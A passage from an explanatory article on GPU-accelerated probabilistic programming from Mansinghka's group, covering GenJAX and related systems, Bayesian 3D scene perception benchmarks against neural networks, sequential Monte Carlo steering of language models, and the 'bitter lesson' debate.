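These ratios may overstate the GPU's advantage, since JAX is not always the best way to use a CPU. Bob Carpenter, who helped develop Stan, a widely used language for statistical models, reported a single test of its gradient calculations in *Stan's autodiff is 4x faster than JAX on CPU*. Stan on a CPU was 4 times as fast as JAX on a CPU, and JAX on a GPU was 5 times as fast as Stan. Comparing JAX only with itself would therefore put the GPU's advantage at about 20 times rather than 5.

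### When 100,000 particles are not enough

Real measurements include mistakes, and a curve fitted to pass near every point will bend towards them. Becker and colleagues therefore extended the curve model with a hidden flag for each point, which marks it as an outlier with probability 0.1. An outlier can fall anywhere between −2 and 2, while any other point falls close to the curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

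The new model describes the data better, but importance sampling does worse with it. With 100,000 particles, about the number at which the GPU's memory began to fill, the method identified the likely outliers but returned a wide spread of curves, several of which fitted badly.

Each particle is a guess at the curve and all the outlier flags at once, much like guessing all twenty coins in the first section. If 2 of 20 points are outliers, a guess from the prior gets every flag right about once in 670 tries, so about 150 of the 100,000 particles have the right flags. Those particles also need a good curve. With a third outlier, only about 17 particles would have the right flags, and a GPU with ten times the memory would barely make up for the difference.

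A hybrid of Gibbs sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much better. The Gibbs step holds the curve fixed and redraws each point's outlier flag. A point 0.05 away from the curve has about a 0.6% chance of being an outlier, and one 0.2 away has about a 91% chance. The flags don't affect each other once the curve is fixed, so the GPU can redraw all of them together. For 20 points, this requires evaluating 40 possibilities, two per point, instead of about a million combinations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then adjusts the curve to fit the points not currently flagged as outliers, and the two steps alternate.

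The evidence for the improvement is a set of plotted curves, without an error score or running times. It is still convincing because guessing fails for a clear reason that would apply to any model with many hidden flags.

### Five good particles against 200 naive ones

The robot localization study does include running times. A simulated robot moves through rooms with a known map and measures its distance to the walls along eight rays. The program has to work out where the robot is from these noisy readings. Becker and colleagues compared three forms of SMC:

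- A *bootstrap filter* with 200 particles guesses each new position from the robot's expected motion, without looking at the new readings.
- A second method also uses 200 particles and adds Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves after resampling.
- A third uses only 5 particles. For each one, it scores a grid of possible positions against the new readings, picks the best, and draws the new position from a normal distribution around it.

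The 5-particle method was the most accurate and took 2.4 milliseconds, while the 200-particle methods took 51.4 and 135.3 milliseconds. The longer time is probably for the method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds work to the bootstrap filter. Better proposals made the program at least 21 times faster on the same hardware, a larger speedup than the GPU gave on any board in the Game of Life.

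This is good evidence for Mansinghka's premise that inference must exploit the structure of the model, though the problem is small and simulated. It also shows that exploiting structure and using parallel hardware can work together. The 5-particle method still does a lot of parallel work, because it evaluates a whole grid of positions at once for each particle, but it concentrates that work near the answer.

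The shortcut depends on the robot's position having only two coordinates. A grid with 25 values for each has 625 points. An object in three dimensions has three coordinates for position and three for orientation, so a grid with 25 values for each would need about 244 million points, and a different shortcut would be needed. GenJAX makes such shortcuts easy to write and fast to run, but in all three studies a person who understood the problem had to think of them.

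### Working around fixed shapes

GenJAX can compile a program only if the size of every array is known in advance, which makes models of unknown size awkward. Rojas Collins built a system called GenUflect that avoids this problem by joining Gen.jl and GenJAX. The user writes one program in Gen.jl and marks the parts that GenUflect should compile for the GPU, while the branching logic stays on the CPU. Each part is a valid Gen program with its own trace, so the usual inference operations still work on the whole program.

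A Dirichlet-process mixture sorts data into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. GenUflect adjusts how much GPU memory it allocates as inference creates new clusters. Inference on this model took more than an hour in Gen and seconds in GenUflect. On a simpler regression problem, GenUflect matched GenJAX's speed and was up to 100 times faster than Gen. As in the curve benchmark, these gains over Gen reflect changes in both software and hardware. GenUflect also requires users to work in two languages and decide which parts of the computation suit which chip.

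Böck and Cito's Upix instead splits a model of varying size into several models of fixed size. For a mixture with an unknown number of clusters, it compiles one program for a single cluster, another for two, and so on. It runs inference on each and combines the results, weighting each by how well its number of clusters explains the data.

Böck and Cito compared Upix with a Gen program on the same laptop chip, without using a GPU. In about a minute and a half, Upix drew ten times as many samples and roughly halved the error, even though compilation took half of its time. The approach fails when there are too many sizes and shapes to consider. They give the example of evolutionary trees with extinct branches, where the number of possible trees grows rapidly and the data rule out very few of them.

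### Direct control of the GPU

GenJAX programs run almost as fast as hand-written JAX, but JAX does not always use a GPU as efficiently as possible. JAX hides decisions about memory and how to divide work among processors. An expert who can make those decisions may, for example, combine several operations so that the GPU doesn't have to store each intermediate result and read it back.

Chung, in *Probabilistic Programming with Low-Level, High-Performance GPU Programmable Inference*, a 2025 MIT thesis that Mansinghka supervised, introduced a system called GenCUDA that allows this. Users write the most demanding parts of a model in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, and GenCUDA still keeps the traces automatically. Chung reports these gains:

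| Task | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on a hierarchical model | up to 3× faster | JAX-based implementations |
| Parallel Gibbs sampling on factor graphs | 5.7× faster | JAX-based implementations |
| Large mixture models | up to 6× as many clusters | limits of existing frameworks |

A *factor graph* shows which unknowns appear together in each term of a model's probability. *A Design Proposal for GraPPL* (Chung, Rojas Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related system and reports a threefold gain over JAX for a similar kind of Gibbs sampling.

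These are the best available estimates of how much speed GenJAX loses by relying on JAX. A factor of 3 to 6 could determine whether a robot reacts in time, but it is much smaller than the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. The faster CUDA code is also harder to write and debug than Python, and it ties the program to Nvidia's chips, while JAX can also compile for CPUs and Google's AI chips.

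### Finding the parallelism automatically

In the Game of Life study, people worked out which cells the GPU could update together. *A Design for Massively Parallel Gibbs Sampling on the GPU* (Ghavami, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2026) proposes a system to do this in software. The system represents the model as a set of factors and applies *graph coloring*, which gives each unknown a color so that no two unknowns that directly affect each other share a color. The GPU can then redraw all the unknowns of one color at once.

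The best way to use the GPU depends on the colouring, but also on how many unknowns the model has and how many values each can take. In a model of a million black or white pixels, each unknown has only two possible values, so it makes sense to update many pixels together. In a model with ten unknowns that could each take 100,000 values, the GPU should instead score the possible values of one unknown in parallel. Other models need a mixture of the two. The system represents each plan for dividing the work as an object called a schedule, which users can set by hand or leave to an automatic tuner.

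Ghavami and colleagues report speedups of "orders of magnitude" on several standard types of model. They call the results preliminary and don't name a baseline in their summary of the design. If the results hold up, their system would be the most important of the new ones for Mansinghka's argument, because it would automate part of the expertise that researchers supplied in the GenJAX studies. But it would do so only for Gibbs sampling, and it would not have produced the robot's grid.

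GenJAX's users have to decide where to apply vmap, and a loop in which each step depends on the one before doesn't seem to allow it. Lim, Lim and colleagues (2025), researchers in South Korea and France, automate the vectorisation of such loops in *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation*. They run all the steps at once, using guesses for the values that earlier steps should have supplied, then repeat the calculation with the values it has just produced until nothing changes.

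In a model of a machine whose hidden state changes over ten steps, a program scoring a proposed history of the machine already has all ten states and only has to pass each one to the next step. It can do this in two parallel rounds instead of ten sequential steps. At worst, the method needs as many rounds as the loop has steps and saves no time.

Lim and colleagues implemented the method for Pyro and tested it on eight models. It ran 1.1 to 6 times as fast as an existing vectorization method, which could not handle all eight, and it used less GPU memory on seven of them. Becker and colleagues write that GenJAX could adopt the technique. The technique speeds up only scoring values the program already has and computing the gradients of those scores. Drawing a new history still takes ten steps in order, because the program must draw each of the machine's states before it can draw the next.

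## GPU inference in 3D vision and language, compared with neural networks

GenJAX's benchmarks mostly compare ways of doing probabilistic inference with each other. For Mansinghka's argument to hold, probabilistic inference also has to compete with trained neural networks on real tasks. His group has tried to show that it can in 3D vision and, more recently, in controlling what language models write.

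### Finding the scene behind an image

A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image. *Inverse graphics* starts from the image and searches for scenes that could have produced it. An inverse graphics program proposes a scene, renders it, compares the rendering with the real image, revises the scene and repeats. In terms of probabilistic inference, the scene is the hidden cause and the comparison gives the likelihood.

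*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) used a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Its program scores each measured point by whether a rendered point lies close to it, allowing for some stray readings. Suppose the scene fills a cubic metre, the rendering contains 1,000 points, "close" means within a centimetre, and one reading in ten is stray. A measured point with one rendered point nearby is then about 2,000 times as probable as a point with none. Moving a mug by a centimetre can bring hundreds of measured points close to rendered ones, so the right position scores far better than its neighbours but is very hard to find by random guessing.

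### 3DP3 and the network it started from

3DP3's task was to find the *pose* (position and orientation) of each household object in a picture, given a list of the objects present. The program first learned each object's shape from five synthetic images, as a grid of small cubes, each with a probability of being solid. Cubes that didn't appear in any image, such as those inside a mug viewed from the side, kept their original probability of 50%.

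3DP3 estimated the poses of objects in real pictures by taking a first estimate from DenseFusion, a neural network trained for this task, and improving it with MCMC. Some MCMC moves shifted an object slightly, while others changed which object was resting on which. A box lying flat on a table can take far fewer poses than one floating in space, so knowing what an object rests on helps narrow down its pose.

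Gothoskar and colleagues tested both systems on 2,949 real images from YCB-Video, a standard robotics dataset with 21 types of object. The table gives the percentage of images in which each system placed the object within a certain average distance of its true pose.

| Object | 3DP3, within 0.5 cm | DenseFusion, within 0.5 cm | 3DP3, within 2 cm | DenseFusion, within 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93 | 50 | 96 | 94 |
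| Large clamp | 68 | 25 | 79 | 79 |
| Power drill | 98 | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| Foam brick | 26 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Mug | 89 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuna can | 81 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

At a threshold of half a centimetre, 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 objects, less accurate on 3 and tied on 1. At 2 centimetres, the two systems scored within two points of each other on every object except one, where DenseFusion led by five. Inference therefore mostly made roughly correct answers more precise, which is useful for a robot that has to grip something. But 3DP3 needed the network's answers as a starting point, so this test can't show that inference could replace the network.

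In a second test, 3DP3 did not use DenseFusion's estimates. The test used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, stacked objects and objects partly out of view. When the edge of the picture cut off a sugar box, 3DP3 placed it within a centimetre 89% of the time, compared with 8% for DenseFusion. The results were mixed when one object stood in front of another: 3DP3 did far better on a coffee can (93% against 13%) but worse on a mustard bottle (84% against 95%). This test is better evidence for the model-based approach, although the researchers designed it themselves.

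3DP3 ran in Gen, not GenJAX, and was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. The factor of eight that Mansinghka gave in his talk is from a year later. Gothoskar and colleagues did not check whether the program's uncertainty estimates for poses were accurate, and they called for more experiments on what the Bayesian treatment adds.

### Bayes3D and 2,048 scenes at a time

Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues (2023) moved the work to a GPU with *Bayes3D*. They wrote it in what they call a JAX-based GPU implementation of Gen, presumably an early GenJAX, though they don't use that name.

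A fine grid over all six coordinates of an object would be far too large, so Bayes3D assumes that every object rests on the table on one face of its bounding box. This leaves two coordinates and an angle, which it searches from coarse to fine. For example, a full grid with 64 values for each of these three unknowns has 262,144 poses. A coarse-to-fine search could instead divide each range into four, score the 64 resulting regions, pick one at random with probability proportional to its score, and divide that region again. After three rounds, it would reach the same resolution with 192 scores.

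SMC uses this search as its proposal and adds objects one at a time. The program first fits a single object to the picture and treats most of the other pixels as stray readings. Each added object accounts for more of those pixels. The model also treats the amount of noise as unknown. When the researchers fixed it at a low value, the program misidentified more objects in noisy images.

Bayes3D is the only one of these vision systems whose uncertainty estimates have been compared with a neural network's in a published test. In the test, a mug's handle could be hidden behind it, so that many angles fit the image equally well. The researchers scored each system's probability distribution over angles by *cross-entropy*, which penalizes both confident errors and unnecessary uncertainty. Bayes3D scored better than a network with about 7 million parameters, even when the network had far more training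 data. In another test, a box partly covered either a hammer or a dumbbell. Small changes in the objects' poses made the network less accurate but barely affected Bayes3D.

These results are encouraging, but the networks used for comparison were weak. They were small, and the researchers trained them only on synthetic images. A large network already trained on millions of photographs would be a stronger baseline. The synthetic scenes also suited Bayes3D, because its model describes almost exactly how such scenes are generated.

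The speed test of Bayes3D did not include a neural network for comparison. Bayes3D tracked a camera moving around one object in synthetic video, starting from a known position. It rendered and scored 2,048 possible scenes in parallel on one GPU of unspecified model, handling about 104 frames per second with images of 25 by 25 pixels and about 14 with images of 200 by 200. For a mustard bottle, the position error fell from 0.13 cm at the lowest resolution to 0.002 cm at 50 by 50 pixels, and was no lower at 200 by 200. The group also used Bayes3D on a real robot arm, but reported only examples from those trials.

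### Gen3D and GenMatter

Gothoskar's 2025 MIT thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming*, which Mansinghka co-advised, combines these ideas in a system called Gen3D. Gen3D models solid matter at several resolutions and tracks it in real time. Gothoskar calls it "competitive with" vision transformers, large neural networks for images, and with 3D Gaussian splatting, a graphics technique that represents a scene as many small translucent blobs. The thesis abstract gives no accuracy or speed figures and does not specify the hardware or whether Gen3D uses GenJAX.

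*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system in this line, which runs in GenJAX, and reports figures for it. The system models a scene as small blobs of matter, with groups of blobs moving together as objects. Each group moves rigidly, but its blobs can deviate a little, so the model can also track a body that bends. Inference uses Gibbs sampling. The program reassigns all the data points to blobs in parallel, then reassigns the blobs to groups, and then updates each group's motion.

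The researchers tested GenMatter on three kinds of video:

| Video | Measure | GenMatter | Neural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dots | Agreement with the judgments of 150 people (r²) | 0.86 | 0.04 (FlowSAM) |
| Rotating objects camouflaged against their background | Pixels assigned correctly | 0.94 | 0.87 (FlowSAM) |
| Real scenes | Overlap of the tracked matter with the true object | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoTracker3) |

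The third row matters most for practical use. GenMatter and CoTracker3 tie there, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. The score was adapted, and it suits blobs better than the single points CoTracker3 tracks. Still, CoTracker3 learned to track from simulated data, while GenMatter had no training for the task.

GenMatter depends on trained networks. For real scenes, one estimates depth, another estimates motion, a third describes the appearance of each part of the image, and a fourth supplies the initial outlines of objects. The probabilistic model combines their outputs. When Li and colleagues removed the groups from the model, the score for real scenes fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so this explicit structure contributes something the networks did not supply.

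With full data, GenMatter processed 0.8 frames per second on an Nvidia L4 data-centre GPU. Using one data point in 128 raised this to 9.8 frames per second without reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that the network that describes appearance has a coarse resolution, so denser sampling adds no information. Accuracy fell sharply only when GenMatter used one point in 512, dropping to 0.56.

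When people disagree about an ambiguous dot display, GenMatter's repeated runs disagree in similar proportions. On one display, 84% of people and 88% of the runs gave the same wrong answer. The model therefore reproduces human uncertainty well, which makes it useful to psychologists, but a robot needs probabilities that match how often it is right. GenMatter also tracks an object badly when it disappears completely behind another.

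### Steering a language model

Mansinghka's group has also applied SMC to text, with a neural network as part of the generative model. This network, a language model, writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Users often need text that obeys a rule, such as a database query that mentions only existing columns. The language model is then the prior and the rule is the likelihood, so the posterior is the language model's distribution restricted to texts that obey the rule.

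The usual method checks every possible next token and removes the ones that break the rule. This can be slow, because the vocabulary may contain over 100,000 tokens. It can also lead to dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule against words longer than five letters. A model may write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, and then have no sensible way to continue.

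SMC avoids this by generating several texts at once, called particles. At each step it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that the language model's next token would have been legal. After "mortg" that probability is tiny, so resampling will probably drop this text and copy a better one. Calculating the probability exactly would again require checking the whole vocabulary, so Lipkin and colleagues estimate it.

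Suppose the text so far ends in "north", and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for "ern", 0.3 for "east", 0.15 for a space and 0.05 for a comma. Only the space and the comma are legal, so the true probability of a legal token is 0.2. The method works as follows:

1. Draw tokens until one is legal, and remove each illegal token after drawing it. Say the program draws "ern" and then a space. The space becomes the next token of the text.
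2. Add up the probabilities of the tokens removed so far, which gives 0.5.
3. Continue drawing from the remaining tokens until another legal one appears, say "east" and then a comma. This round only helps with the estimate, so the program discards the comma.
4. Subtract the sum in step 2 from 1, and divide by one more than the total number of rejections. This gives 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

A single estimate can be far from 0.2, but the average over all possible draws is exactly 0.2, which is enough for SMC to remain correct. The method saves no work with four tokens, but with 100,000 it will usually need only a few checks if the language model already gives most of the probability to legal tokens.

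Lipkin and colleagues found their approach faster and more accurate than the best existing methods on five tasks, including database queries and molecular design. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used SMC with exact weights for rules that were quick to check and added slower checks, such as running a partly written program on a test case. On four tasks, this method let small open language models outperform models more than eight times larger. It also did better than methods that check only finished texts, while using 5 to 10 times fewer particles.

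Running eight particles of a small model can take about as much arithmetic as running a model eight times larger once, so some of this gain comes from using a similar amount of computation differently. The method also needs a rule or score that a program can apply to unfinished text, which exists for code but not for most essays.

Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output came to the true posterior, and the closest methods tended to do best on the tasks. This tests Mansinghka's thesis more directly than the vision results do, because it links better inference to better answers with the same language model.

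*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps the few most probable partial texts. Loula Guimarães de Campos develops the approach in his thesis under the name GenLM. GenLM builds on Lew and colleagues' software for language models, not on GenJAX.

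### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the tendency of computation to beat built-in knowledge the "bitter lesson". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 Transformer article on rivals to language models, uses a medical program from the 1970s to illustrate the problem with built-in knowledge. The program's developers turned doctors' advice into hundreds of rules, but the program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words.

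One can make the same objection to these vision systems. Bayes3D assumes that objects rest on a table and never on each other. GenMatter has a fixed number of blobs, which causes trouble when new objects enter the scene. Someone has to notice each assumption and write a better one, while a network's developers can often just add data. Parts of these systems already support Sutton's view, since 3DP3 started from a trained network's output and GenMatter uses four networks to turn raw video into input for its model.

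Defenders of the approach can reply that the inference methods are general, since SMC and Gibbs sampling contain no facts about mugs. GenMatter partly supports this, because the same basic model and sampler handle dots, camouflaged objects and real scenes, with different inputs. But across the whole line of work, the researchers designed a new inference algorithm for each system. They reused the mathematics and the software but had to supply their own knowledge of each problem.

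The other reply is that people need not write the models by hand. 3DP3 and Bayes3D learned object shapes from a few images, and the project's time-series programs are learned almost entirely from data. But in 3D vision, people still wrote the parts about cameras, surfaces, contact and motion. Mansinghka suggested in 2022 that language models could translate English into probabilistic programs. He showed a prototype that turned a question about which software developers were underpaid into a query on a model learned from survey data. GenLM makes such translation more reliable. However, writing a query for an existing model is much easier than writing a good model of a new domain, and no language model wrote the models in these vision systems.

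Sutton's argument also implies that accuracy should keep rising as computation grows, which the vision systems have not yet achieved. Bayes3D's error for the mustard bottle stopped falling at 50 by 50 pixels, and GenMatter did no better with 128 times as much data per frame. In both cases, the extra data probably contained little new information. If so, better results would require richer models or better inputs rather than more particles.

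GenLM fits the bitter lesson best. A better language model gives better proposals and faster sampling, so the method benefits from scaling neural networks instead of competing with it.

### Mansinghka's 2022 examples today

Self-driving cars were Mansinghka's main example of the limits of deep learning. He said the industry's approach, which relies heavily on data and simulation, could not produce "a technology that's globally deployable". Transformer reports that Waymo's system has now driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, so the approach had not reached its limit when Argo AI closed. Waymo's progress does not refute his claim about global deployment, because its cars still drive in only some cities.

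The argument about data efficiency has held up better. The article's author had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Waymo's mileage amounts to hundreds of human lifetimes, yet its cars still sometimes make strange mistakes, such as driving in circles.

Mansinghka also noted that deep learning companies rely on hand-built knowledge more than they seem to, because people design the simulators that produce much of their training data. That point is weaker now that neural networks can learn to generate simulated environments. Investors have backed the idea that AI needs a model of the world, but mostly in neural form. World Labs and AMI Labs, two start-ups building learned world models, have each raised about a billion dollars. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million.

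Still, there is some evidence that learned models can predict well while representing the world incorrectly. In a study described in Transformer, a network predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, although its internal map contained impossible routes. An explicit map would make such errors easier to find, but a car using one would not necessarily drive better. In 2022 Mansinghka proposed testing this by moving a vision system from Boston to Bombay and seeing whether the car hits anything. His group does not seem to have published a result.
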